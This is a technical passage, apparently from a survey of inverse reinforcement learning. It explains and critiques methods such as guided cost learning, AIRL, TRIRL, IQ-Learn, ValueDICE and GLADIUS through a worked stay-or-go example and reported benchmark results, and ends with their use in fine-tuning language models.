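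The two networks can also be hard to balance. A near-perfect discriminator gives D close to 1 for everything the learner does, so the cost stays close to 0 and small improvements in the learner's behaviour barely change it. On a simulated four-legged robot, Diwan and colleagues found that GAIL was very sensitive to how much they trained the discriminator and typically failed when the discriminator was nearly perfect.

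### Guided cost learning and AIRL

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel published in 2016, also alternates between fitting a cost and improving a policy, but it starts from maximum likelihood. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give its objective. With the trajectory probabilities of the original maximum-entropy model, the loss to minimise is

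average cost of the demonstrations + log Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−cost(τ)) over all possible trajectories τ. Z is too large a sum to compute directly, so the method samples trajectories from the current policy q and estimates

Z ≈ average of exp(−cost(τ)) / q(τ).

Dividing by q(τ) corrects for the difference between the current policy and the one that the current cost implies, so the cost can be updated before the policy has converged.

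However, the correction becomes unreliable if the policies are too different. Suppose we drop discounting from the stay-or-go example, so that the right cost of staying is log 2. If q stays half the time, every sampled trajectory gives exactly Z = 2. If q stays only 20% of the time, each extra stay multiplies a trajectory's contribution by 2.5. The average is still correct in expectation, but rare long trajectories contribute so much that its variance is infinite, as it is whenever q stays less than 25% of the time.

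Ho and Ermon expect guided cost learning to need fewer interactions than GAIL because it fits a model of the environment. However, it requires dynamics that are close to linear over short periods. Ghanem and colleagues extend guided cost learning to infer an opponent's goals in real time. The logarithm of an average can't be split into one term per demonstration, so they minimise an upper bound that can be split this way. They update the cost function with an approximate Newton step after every new observation.

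Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), changes GAIL's discriminator so that a cost remains when training ends. Diwan and colleagues give the formula in terms of rewards. With costs, it becomes

D = π(a | s) / ( π(a | s) + exp(−f) ), where f = c(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The function f is a cost c plus a shaping term built from a potential Φ, and AIRL learns c and Φ with separate networks. If the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator still outputs 1/2 everywhere, but this now requires exp(−f) = π(a | s), so f = −log π(a | s).

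In the example, f must be 0.693 for both actions. If we fix the cost of going at 0, the equation for going gives Φ(A) = −0.693. The equation for staying is then c − 0.1 × (−0.693) = 0.693, so c is 0.624, the exact dual optimum. The potential is minus the soft value of state A. If we instead set Φ to zero, both actions cost 0.693, which is another optimal pair.

Before the learner matches the expert, an ideal discriminator gives f = −log π + log(ρ/ρ_E), which depends on the learner's current policy. The match is never perfect in practice, so some of this dependence remains. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that the cost from an adversarial discriminator typically doesn't transfer to a new task, because it depends too much on the policy and environment it was trained with.

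### One policy update for each cost update

Zeng and colleagues return to the dual function, in its form as the likelihood of the expert's actions, and replace the inner solve with a single round of soft policy iteration. Each round of their algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the soft values Q(s,a) of following the current policy under the current cost.
2. Set the new policy's probabilities in proportion to exp Q(s,a).
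3. Sample one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the new policy.
4. Change the cost parameters by the step size times the difference between the two trajectories' discounted cost gradients, learner minus expert.

The last step uses the usual constraint violation, estimated from two trajectories. This estimate is biased because the policy is not fully optimal for the current cost. Zeng and colleagues control the bias by running the policy and cost updates on different time scales, so that the policy converges faster than the cost changes.

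Let eₖ be the largest error in the soft values at round k, compared with the values of the optimal policy. One round of policy iteration multiplies the old error by at most γ, and changing the cost adds some new error:

eₖ ≤ γ eₖ₋₁ + 2 L_q × (change in the cost parameters),

where L_q limits how fast the optimal soft values change with the parameters. If every change is at most Δ, the error settles at no more than 2L_qΔ/(1 − γ), which is 20L_qΔ at γ = 0.9. The policy therefore stays as close to optimal as one likes, provided the cost steps are small enough.

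For a run of K rounds, Zeng and colleagues recommend a step size proportional to 1/√K for the cost update. The average policy error and the average squared gradient of the likelihood then both shrink at least as fast as 1/√K. Halving the gradient's typical size may therefore take 16 times as many rounds. With linear costs, a vanishing gradient means a global optimum, but with a neural network the optimum may be only local.

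The theorem assumes that every policy eventually visits all states and settles into a stable pattern. The stay-or-go example does not meet this assumption, because an ended episode never restarts. The theorem also assumes that the cost's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters, which is not true of many neural networks. The first step takes more computation than it appears to, because finding the exact soft values of even a fixed policy requires solving a linear system or sweeping repeatedly over the states. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced the first two steps with a few updates of soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards entropy.

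The algorithm still works well in the example when the occupancies are exact. The cost of going is fixed at 0, the step size is 0.2, and the run starts with a staying cost of 0 and a policy that stays half the time. The staying cost is within 0.01 of the optimum after 10 updates, compared with 8 when each inner problem is solved fully. One soft Bellman sweep per round is also enough. Starting from soft values of zero, the staying cost overshoots to 0.67 but is within 0.01 of the optimum after 13 updates, which take 13 sweeps in total. Full dual ascent takes fewer updates but needs many sweeps for each.

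Zeng and colleagues tested the method on five locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a single demonstration per task. They averaged results over six random seeds and used soft actor-critic in every method except behavioural cloning. On a four-legged robot, their method scored 4,984, compared with 1,154 for GAIL and 5,926 for the expert. Its advantage over f-IRL, an earlier method that also alternates single updates but has no convergence guarantee, was much smaller. f-IRL scored 4,572 on the same robot, and on the half-cheetah it beat the version of their method whose cost function depends on both states and actions.

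They also transferred a recovered cost to a robot with disabled legs. A policy trained on that cost scored 188, which is 59% of the 320 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. The costs recovered by f-IRL and AIRL transferred less well, with scores of 156 and 130.

### Working from recorded data only

These methods all let the learner interact with the environment. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) adapts the alternation to learn the cost from a fixed dataset, without interaction. It uses a cost function and a table or network of soft values Q(s,a), with no separate policy.

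The first step fits Q to the current cost with conservative Q-learning. This minimises the error in the soft Bellman equation plus a penalty on high values for actions that are not in the data. The second step updates the cost. Park points out that the likelihood of the expert's actions depends only on Q, so if Q is fixed, its gradient with respect to the cost is zero. The cost is instead fitted by regression to

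γV(s′) − Q(s,a), where V(s′) = log Σₐ′ exp Q(s′,a′).

This is the soft Bellman equation solved for the cost. If Q already satisfied that equation exactly, the regression would return the old cost and nothing would change. The learning signal must therefore come from the conservative penalty, which is proportional to the average of

log Σₐ′ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a) = −log π(a | s).

The penalty is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. With a table of values and deterministic transitions, both steps can stop producing changes only when the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the data, as in behavioural cloning. If the dataset mixes expert and inferior behaviour, the penalty favours both.

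Park proves convergence by assuming that one full round brings any two cost functions closer together. This is a strong assumption, since without the penalty a round could leave every cost unchanged. The proof also defines the cost update as maximising the likelihood with Q held fixed, but Park has already shown that this likelihood doesn't depend on the cost.

The experiments are more encouraging. Park trained new policies on the recovered costs in four MuJoCo tasks, this time with access to the simulator. With one demonstration, the method beat three baselines in three tasks and was slightly behind ValueDICE, a distribution-matching method, on the half-cheetah. Cloning failed in all four tasks, but its policy never trains in the simulator, so the extra interaction may explain much of the difference between it and Park's method.

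### Limiting how far the cost moves

A single-loop method may converge in the long run while the likelihood falls in some rounds. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, look for cost updates that never lower it. They keep the old policy's occupancy measure ρ_old fixed and use L(ρ_old, c′) to approximate g(c′) at a new cost c′. By the supergradient argument, this approximation is never too low, so it may promise an improvement that doesn't exist. They therefore prove a bound in the other direction:

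g(c′) ≥ L(ρ_old, c′) − C × (largest change in any cost).

The two sides are equal at c′ = c, so choosing the c′ that maximises the right side can't lower g. The constant C depends on the number of actions, the discount factor and the largest possible cost. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1, C is about 111,000.

However, this C is so large that the procedure never changes the cost. Two occupancy measures differ by at most 2/(1 − γ) in total, so changing each cost by up to δ can raise L(ρ_old, c′) by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The penalty, Cδ, always exceeds this gain because C is greater than 2/(1 − γ)² for any problem with at least two actions. The guarantee that the likelihood never falls is therefore trivially true. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and makes the updates excessively small.

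In the stay-or-go example, g is smooth, so a penalty on the squared change would give a useful guarantee. The earlier step size of 0.064 never lowers the dual value there. Chen and colleagues' theorem also assumes exact policy optimisation, so it does not justify skipping the inner solve.

The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces C with a weight that adapts during training. The weight rises when the cost changes by more than a target amount and falls when it changes by less. PIRO measures this change as the square root of the summed squared differences in cost over sampled state-action pairs. It updates the policy with a few rounds of soft actor-critic.

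Chen and colleagues used one demonstration for most tasks and averaged the results over five runs. In five MuJoCo tasks, PIRO scored 1–18% higher than Zeng and colleagues' method, and outscored the expert in four of them. GAIL did slightly better than PIRO on the hopper, a one-legged robot. PIRO's advantage was larger in three mazes. In the medium-sized maze, however, it scored only 9.4, compared with 3.4 for the best baselines and 26.9 for the expert.

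It is unclear how much of this comes from limiting the cost change. The settings listed for the MuJoCo tasks use one gradient step on the cost per round. That step starts from the old cost, where the change is zero and the penalty has no well-defined gradient, so the penalty may have had little influence.

### A trust-region policy is optimal for a smaller cost step

Trust region inverse reinforcement learning (TRIRL), developed by Diwan and colleagues, keeps the policy exactly optimal for the current cost while searching only near the old policy. It first makes a large change to the cost, then improves the policy within a limited distance of the old one. It then shrinks the cost change so that the new policy is optimal for the resulting cost.

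Suppose π_old is optimal for the current cost c, with soft values V. Propose a new cost c̃ = c + εd, where d is some direction and ε is now a step size. The trust-region problem is to find the best policy for c̃ whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_old is below a limit. Let η ≥ 0 be the multiplier on this limit. Up to a constant, the policy minimises

Σ ρ log π + Σ ρ c̃ + η Σ ρ ( log π − log π_old ),

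where the sums run over state-action pairs and the first term is minus the causal entropy. Collecting the two log π terms and dividing by 1 + η gives

Σ ρ log π + Σ ρ ( c̃ − η log π_old ) / (1 + η).

This is an ordinary entropy-regularised problem with a different cost. Since π_old is optimal for c, the soft Bellman recursion gives

−log π_old(a | s) = c(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) + V(s).

The terms containing V are potential shaping, so removing them doesn't change the optimal policy. The trust-region policy is therefore optimal, without any distance limit, for the cost

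( c̃ + ηc ) / (1 + η) = c + ( ε/(1 + η) ) d.

So the policy is fully optimal for a step of ε/(1 + η) in the same direction. TRIRL records this smaller step as the new cost, so the next round again starts with a matching policy and cost.

In the stay-or-go example, the first round of dual ascent with a step size of 0.2 raises the cost of staying from 0 to 0.490. The old policy stays 83.5% of the time, and the optimal policy for the new cost stays 56.4% of the time. With η = 1, the trust-region policy stays 69.5% of the time. This policy is exactly the optimal one for a cost of 0.245, half the proposed step.

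The theorem requires the initial policy to be optimal for the initial recorded cost. TRIRL starts with zero costs and a uniform policy, which do not meet this condition in the example. However, the derivation also shows that this error shrinks. The error is the difference between the recorded cost and the cost for which the policy is actually optimal, and each exact trust-region update multiplies it by η/(1 + η). It halves every round at η = 1 but takes about 42 rounds to halve at η = 60.

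For the direction d, TRIRL uses the log ratio of the two occupancy measures. The new cost is

(1 − ε) c + εβ log( ρ/ρ_E ),

where ρ is the current policy's occupancy measure and β sets how closely the learner should match the expert. This comes from penalising the mismatch with β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of requiring an exact match. With both measures scaled to sum to 1, the gradient of the penalised dual is ρ − ρ̂, where ρ̂ is proportional to ρ_E exp(c/β). The inner product of the gradient and the update direction is

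β Σ ( ρ − ρ̂ ) log( ρ/ρ̂ ) = β [ KL(ρ ‖ ρ̂) + KL(ρ̂ ‖ ρ) ],

which is never negative. A small enough step therefore raises the dual value. Diwan and colleagues conclude that improvement is monotonic, but their proof gives only the direction. Nothing in it guarantees that ε/(1 + η) is small enough, and if the trust region doesn't constrain the policy, η is zero and the step doesn't shrink at all.

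TRIRL estimates the log ratio with the same kind of classifier as GAIL, but adds the result to a running cost, so the cost remains when the learner almost matches the expert. In the example with β = 100, the learner ends up staying 50.16% of the time and the recovered cost of staying is 0.620, close to the exact 0.624. But β also multiplies the classifier's errors, so an error of 0.01 in the log ratio would change the cost by 1, more than the cost itself.

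### How TRIRL performs with neural networks

Diwan and colleagues tested TRIRL on a small grid world, where they computed every quantity exactly. It recovered the expert's policy, and the dual value rose throughout. But they computed each trust-region policy with soft value iteration, so every round still required solving a complete planning problem. TRIRL saves computation in large problems, where a local search with a policy network takes far less work than training to convergence.

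For these problems, the method departs from the theorem in several ways:

- A classifier estimates the log ratio from limited samples.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, only approximately finds the best policy in the trust region.
- The main version limits the policy change separately in every state, while the theorem limits the average change. It then uses the largest multiplier found in a batch of states to set the cost step.
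- The cost is a weighted sum of all past classifiers. TRIRL stores about the last hundred and approximates the older ones with a single network.

A simpler version fixes η in advance and adds the divergence to the policy's loss. This is closer to the theorem, which holds for any η, but a suitable η is hard to choose because it depends on the scale of the costs.

Diwan and colleagues compared both versions with five other methods on five MuJoCo tasks and three tasks with simulated Unitree robots. They tuned every method separately for each task and ran 20 random seeds. They scaled the results so that 1 matches the expert's performance and combined them using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs.

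| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| TRIRL, main version | 0.788 |
| TRIRL, fixed η | 0.629 |
| GAIL | 0.330 |
| LSIQ | 0.180 |
| AIRL | 0.169 |
| AMP | 0.117 |
| NEAR | 0.099 |

The main version of TRIRL scored 2.4 times as high as GAIL, the best of the other methods. Neither using TRIRL's policy update in GAIL nor storing past classifiers without correcting the cost step matched this score, which is good evidence that the correction matters. However, the comparison leaves out the single-loop methods of Zeng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, which are more natural baselines than GAIL.

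TRIRL also takes more time and memory. On the four-legged robot, it needed about 82 seconds per million environment steps with a hundred stored classifiers, compared with 51 for GAIL. Storing only one classifier reduced this to 71 seconds and still gave better results than GAIL.

A better test of the theorem is to freeze the recovered cost and train a new policy on it from scratch. If the final policy were optimal for that cost, the new policy should do equally well. Diwan and colleagues ran this test with a version whose cost is linear in learned features. The table shows the scores of the original and retrained policies.

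| Task | TRIRL, original | TRIRL, retrained | AIRL, original | AIRL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

AIRL did better than TRIRL in the original hopper training, but its learned cost function was much less useful for retraining. Policies retrained on TRIRL's cost functions almost fully reproduced its original behaviour in the maze, but scored 16% to 31% lower in the other three tasks. Some of this loss may come from PPO failing to find the best policy for the frozen cost function, and the rest from approximations that keep the policy and cost function from matching exactly.

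## Eliminating the policy by a change of variables

Single-loop methods represent the policy and the cost separately, and much of their difficulty is in keeping the policy close to optimal for the current cost. Searching over the soft values Q(s,a) avoids this difficulty, because any table of soft values determines both a policy and a cost for which that policy is optimal.

### From soft values to costs

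Finding Q from the cost takes many sweeps, but going the other way takes a single step. Pick any numbers Q(s,a). As before, V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) and π(a | s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) ). The cost is then

c(s,a) = γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − Q(s,a).

This is the inverse soft Bellman map, which solves the soft Bellman recursion for the cost, so Q satisfies the recursion for c. Each cost has only one such Q, so planning with c would return the same Q table, and π is the optimal policy for c. Applying the map takes about as much computation as one sweep.

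In the stay-or-go example, if Q is 0 for both actions, then V = 0.693 and the learner stays half the time. The cost of going is 0 and the cost of staying is 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624, which is the exact answer found earlier. If we raise Q(A,stay) to 1, the learner stays 73% of the time and the cost of staying falls to 0.182. Any other pair of Q values would also give a policy that is exactly optimal for the cost computed from them.

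### The IQ-Learn objective

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, used this correspondence to remove the inner step from inverse reinforcement learning. With a penalty ψ on the cost, the dual problem is to maximise

−Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) − Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) c(s,a) − ψ(c),

where finding V for a given c means solving a planning problem. If Q is the unknown instead, the problem becomes

maximise over Q: Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) [ Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) ] − Σₛ p₀(s) V(s) − ψ(c_Q),

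where V is the log-sum-exp of Q and c_Q is the cost given by the map. There is nothing left to solve inside the objective. The joint convex program for small problems also avoids planning, but it needs a constraint for every state, while here the Bellman equation holds by construction.

Without a penalty, the objective is concave in Q because V is convex and appears only with a minus sign. A quadratic penalty k Σ ρ_E c² preserves concavity as long as no cost falls below −1/(2k). If a neural network produces Q, the objective is generally not concave in the network's parameters.

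As before, the choice of penalty determines how the method measures mismatch. Garg and colleagues list three natural choices:

| Restriction on the cost | Measure of mismatch |
|---|---|
| Size at most R | 2R × total variation distance |
| Slope at most K | K × Wasserstein-1 distance |
| Penalty αc², weighted by the expert's visits | χ²-divergence / (4α) |

Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two occupancy measures. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that visits must move to turn one measure into the other. The χ²-divergence sums the squared differences, each divided by the expert's occupancy at that point.

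With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that is usually too hard to compute, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network with soft actor-critic. The change of variables then no longer eliminates the policy. On Atari games, where actions are discrete, they report scores 3 to 7 times those of earlier methods with a third of the environment interaction.

### Without a penalty, the method is behavioural cloning

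Now set ψ to zero. As in the earlier derivation of maximum likelihood, the flow constraints let us combine the terms that contain V, and the objective reduces to

Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) [ Q(s,a) − V(s) ] = Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) log π(a | s).

This is the likelihood that dual ascent maximises, but it no longer contains the transition probabilities. We can choose Q independently in each state, and the best policy matches the expert's action frequencies in every state, which is behavioural cloning. With an unrestricted cost and no penalty, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is therefore cloning followed by one application of the map. Dual ascent arrives at the same policy but solves a planning problem in every round. On the four recorded episodes, cloning with discounted counts gives a 44% chance of staying, and the map turns this into the cost of 0.766 found earlier.

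A penalty makes the result differ from cloning. With the quadratic penalty, the objective is

Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) [ log π(a | s) − k c(s,a)² ].

In the example, the learner stays 53% of the time at k = 0.1 and 64% at k = 1, moving towards the 84% that is optimal when all costs are zero. With exact data and only one state, the penalty only distorts the policy. In larger problems, it also links states together. An action can be likely and incur little penalty only if it leads to states with high soft values, so evidence about later states affects the policy in earlier ones.

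Restricting the cost to a weighted sum of features also links states, because they share the same weights. The tables Q that correspond to such costs form a curved set, which is awkward to search directly, so the joint convex program is better suited to this case.

Even with the quadratic penalty, the objective contains no values of Q in states the expert never visits. A learner that reaches such a state has no more guidance than a cloned policy would. The online version of IQ-Learn also uses the learner's own experience. The flow constraints hold for every policy, so one can replace the term Σ p₀V with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over the learner's visits. This doesn't change the exact objective, but it trains the network in more states.

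### ValueDICE and its relation to cloning

An earlier method, ValueDICE, uses a similar change of variables. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, wanted to match occupancies without collecting new data after every policy update. With both occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1, they minimise

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_E) = maximum over x of Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) x(s,a) − log Σₛ,ₐ ρ_E(s,a) exp x(s,a).

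The best x is log(ρ/ρ_E) plus a constant, so x acts as a cost on visiting a pair more often than the expert does. The first sum seems to need data from the learner. But suppose we write

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ ν(s′,a′) ],

where the learner's policy chooses a′. Then ν is the learner's expected total of x from that point on, and the first sum telescopes to (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the start. The other sum uses only the expert's data. ValueDICE therefore needs no explicit cost and no separate reinforcement learning step, but it still has to train a policy against ν.

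*SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) points out that gradients estimated from small batches are biased, because the objective contains the logarithm of an average. If a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the logarithm of its average is 0.693, but the average of its logarithm is 0.549. The paper also argues that mixing in the learner's past experience, which ValueDICE does when demonstrations are scarce, changes the matching problem.

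ValueDICE beat cloning when both had only recorded data. This was surprising because, in theory, no offline method can do much better than cloning in the worst case. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that ValueDICE with a discount factor of zero could still beat the cloning baseline, so looking ahead could not explain the whole advantage. They also proved that, at a discount factor of zero in the tabular setting, the cloned policy is an optimal solution of ValueDICE's offline objective.

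The proof does not cover the usual discount factor of 0.99. Li and colleagues prove a stronger result for a related method that minimises the summed absolute difference in occupancies. With one expert trajectory and a fixed horizon, the cloned policy is that method's only optimum. They expect the same of other offline matching methods, since none of them has information about unvisited states.

Regularisation explains much of the rest. ValueDICE's code penalised the network weights, and the original cloning baseline overfitted. With weight decay, cloning also nearly matched the expert from a single trajectory. The test tasks were also easy, with deterministic transitions and little variation in starting states. When Li and colleagues subsampled the expert's trajectory, ValueDICE did worse than GAIL. In a subsampled dataset, most of the recorded next states have no recorded action.

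### LS-IQ and penalties on the learner's visits

IQ-Learn's quadratic penalty applies only to state-action pairs in the expert's data. If the expert never takes an action, the penalty on that action's cost has zero weight, so the cost can still grow without limit. For the expert who never stays, the recovered cost of staying is infinite at every k. The χ²-divergence has the same problem, since it divides by the expert's visits.

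Garg and colleagues' code for continuous control avoids this by penalising costs on the learner's visits as well. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this does. With half the weight on each set of visits, and occupancies scaled to sum to 1, the best cost is

c(s,a) = (1/k) × ( ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a) ) / ( ρ(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a) ),

which always lies between −1/k and 1/k. The corresponding mismatch is the χ²-divergence between the expert and an even mixture of expert and learner, which is also bounded.

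Completing the square shows that, apart from the entropy term, the objective fits the implied costs by least squares to fixed targets of −1/k on the expert's pairs and 1/k on the learner's. The method therefore resembles ordinary Q-learning with a known cost. Al-Hafez and colleagues use the known range of costs to limit Q and to assign proper values to states that end an episode. The method also resembles SQIL, an earlier algorithm that gives the expert's actions a reward of 1 and the learner's a reward of 0.

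However, the penalty now depends on the policy, so the best policy is no longer the one that Q implies. At equal weights, the learner must minimise c − kc²/2 instead of c. For an action that only the learner takes, this halves the fitted cost from 1/k to 1/(2k). LS-IQ trains an extra network to make this correction.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also describe O-NAIL (Arenz and Neumann, 2020), which derives non-adversarial updates from a trust region, improves the policy with soft actor-critic, and can be viewed as a special case of IQ-Learn. In Al-Hafez and colleagues' own experiments, LS-IQ did better than the leading alternatives, especially in environments where episodes can end early. But GAIL beat LS-IQ in the later comparison by Diwan and colleagues, so avoiding adversarial training does not reliably improve imitation.

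### Reading costs from choice probabilities

Economists were deriving values from choices decades before IQ-Learn. Hotz and Miller's estimator avoids repeated planning because differences in soft values follow directly from the probabilities of the agent's choices:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s).

If an agent chooses a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time, the difference is 1.386. What remains unknown is one number per state, the overall level of Q. Economists usually determine it by assuming that they know the cost of one action in every state, called the anchor action. Since V(s) = Q(s,b) − log π(b | s), the anchor b satisfies

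Q(s,b) = −c(s,b) + γ E[ Q(s′,b) − log π(b | s′) ].

This is a linear equation for each state, and discounting guarantees a unique solution. In the stay-or-go example, anchoring the cost of going at 0 gives Q = 0 for both actions and a staying cost of 0.624. Anchoring the cost of staying at 0 gives Q = 6.238 for both actions and a going cost of −6.238. Both costs fit the expert's behaviour perfectly, so choosing between them requires information from outside the data.

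Hotz and Miller's estimator also needs transition probabilities, but a recent method called GenPQR does not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that the cost −log π(a | s) explains any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Under this cost every soft value V(s) is zero, so the optimal policy is π. All other costs that explain π differ from this one by potential shaping.

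The user picks a reference policy μ and specifies its average cost g(s) in each state. An anchor action is the special case where μ always takes that action. The method then has three steps:

1. Fit a classifier to the expert's choices and set u(s,a) = −log π(a | s).
2. Estimate W(s,a), the expected discounted total of u − g after taking action a and then following μ.
3. Set c(s,a) = W(s,a) − Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s) W(s,a′) + g(s).

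In the example, u is 0.693 for both actions. If μ always goes, at a cost of 0, then W is 0.693 for going and 0.693 + 0.9 × 0.693 = 1.317 for staying. The difference is again 0.624.

The second step is ordinary policy evaluation, which one can do by repeated regression. Each round fits a regression to u − g plus γ times the previous estimate of W at the observed next state. The regression averages over random outcomes, so one need not model them. This may take more than "a few" regressions, since at γ = 0.9 it takes 22 rounds to cut the initial error tenfold.

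Rare actions are the main weakness, because small errors in their probabilities cause large errors in the cost. If the true probability is 0.01 and the classifier outputs 0.001, u is too high by 2.3.

In simulations with 100 random seeds, GenPQR recovered costs more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on observations of a fixed anchor action. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 2,500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. As the number of actions grew to 40, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5, because GenPQR learns from transitions after every action.

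Comparing the values of two policies doesn't require an anchor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that every cost that explains the expert gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. For instance, always staying costs 6.238 more than always going, whether both actions cost 0.693 or staying costs 0.624 and going costs 0.

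### Recovering the cost when outcomes are random

Q mixes the expert's costs with the dynamics, so a policy based on Q can be wrong when the dynamics change. Suppose the environment changes so that staying ends the episode half the time. If staying costs 0.624 and going costs 0, an agent with those costs would now stay 40% of the time, but a policy based on the old Q would still stay 50%. To predict this change we need the cost, and recovering it from Q requires the average soft value of the next state. Computing that average takes either a transition model or a second regression.

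Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, fit Q and this average together. Their objective is the average over the data of

−log π(a | s) + [ −c(s,b) + γ E V(s′) − Q(s,b) ]²,

where the second term applies only when the recorded action is the anchor b. The likelihood determines the differences between actions, and the squared Bellman error determines the level. The other actions need no Bellman term because their costs are free to take whatever values Q implies.

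Minimising the squared error from single transitions penalises Q for randomness in the environment. Suppose Q is correct and the next soft value is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The true Bellman error is zero, but with γ = 0.9 the error computed from a single outcome is 1.8 or −1.8, and its square is 3.24. IQ-Learn's quadratic penalty has the same bias if it is computed this way.

Kang and colleagues train a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict the next soft value, and subtract γ² times its squared prediction error. In this case ζ is 0 and the correction is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, which removes the bias exactly. The recovered cost is γζ(s,a) − Q(s,a). Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates gradient steps on ζ and Q. They prove that it converges to the global optimum if the function class contains the true Q and the network's outputs at the data points can vary independently enough. Very wide networks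 meet the second condition with high probability.

This test of GLADIUS used a simulated version of Rust's bus-engine problem, where the monthly maintenance cost equals the mileage level and a replacement costs 5. The table shows the average percentage error in the recovered rewards with 1,000 trajectories. The extra variables have no effect on the rewards, but the algorithms are not given this information.

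| Extra state variables | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 113% | 72% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 112% | 151% |
| 100 | 11% | 321% | 289% |

With no extra variables, Rust's method had an error of 0.7%, even though it was given the transition probabilities and the linear form of the costs. GLADIUS's result is impressive, but the comparison with IQ-Learn and cloning is weak evidence of how well those two methods imitate. Cloning leaves the level of Q arbitrary, and IQ-Learn's penalty favours small costs instead of the known cost of the anchor, so nothing in either method leads it to the particular cost used as the correct answer in the test.

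Kang and colleagues give a more general argument against recovering rewards by occupancy matching. They prove that the difference in expected reward between expert and learner equals the Bellman error in the learner's values, averaged over the expert's visits. Matching therefore makes the average error zero, but an error of 1 in one state could cancel an error of −1 in another.

This is a limitation if only the total rewards match. If the full occupancy measures match, Syed and colleagues' theorem implies that the two policies agree in every state the expert visits, so these errors vanish in those states. The more basic difficulty is that the policy doesn't determine the absolute level of the soft values. In the stay-or-go example, setting both soft values to 0 or both to 5 gives the same policy, but only the first choice satisfies the Bellman equation when going has zero reward.

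Kang and colleagues argue that cloning should be enough for imitation alone, since it drops the Bellman term. Their results on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, are mixed. With seven demonstrations, cloning scored 106% of the expert's average, IQ-Learn 105% and GLADIUS 101%. With one demonstration, the scores were 103%, 84% and 107% respectively.

### Language models

A transition model is unnecessary when outcomes are deterministic and known. In text generation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is that text with the token added. The average over next states therefore has only one term, and the function ζ in GLADIUS is unnecessary.

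A language model outputs a number, called a logit, for every next token and turns the logits into probabilities with the same formula that turns Q into a policy. We can therefore treat the logits as the values of Q. One pass of the model over a recorded text then gives everything needed to compute each token's implied cost, γV(s′) − Q(s,a).

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to fine-tune language models. They minimise the average over recorded tokens of

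−log π(a | s) + λ [ V(s) + log π(a | s) − γ V(s′) ]².

The bracketed term is the negative of the implied cost, so this objective is the penalised likelihood from earlier, with λ in place of k. At λ = 0 it is standard next-token training, which does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The penalty makes that level meaningful. Training does not require generating text from the model.

The penalty can also make a model's answers more varied. Suppose that a prompt has two possible one-token answers, which make up 75% and 25% of the data, and that finished texts have a soft value of zero. Standard training reproduces these proportions. With λ = 1, the model gives the common answer only 60% of the time, because the penalty pulls the two answers' costs closer together, and equal costs would make the answers equally likely.

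Wulfmeier and colleagues tested models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on tasks including maths problems, summarisation and translation. IQ-Learn matched or slightly beat standard training on task performance, with clearer gains on maths and reasoning, and produced more diverse answers. Recorded data alone gave most of the benefit. They also tried GAIL, which needed a model already trained in the standard way and extra loss terms to remain stable. These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the results don't establish how large the benefit would be at that scale.

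Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train language models on human comparisons, relies on a closely related change of variables. If γ = 1 and a finished text has a soft value of zero, the token costs of a response telescope to

total cost = −log π(response | prompt) − V(prompt).

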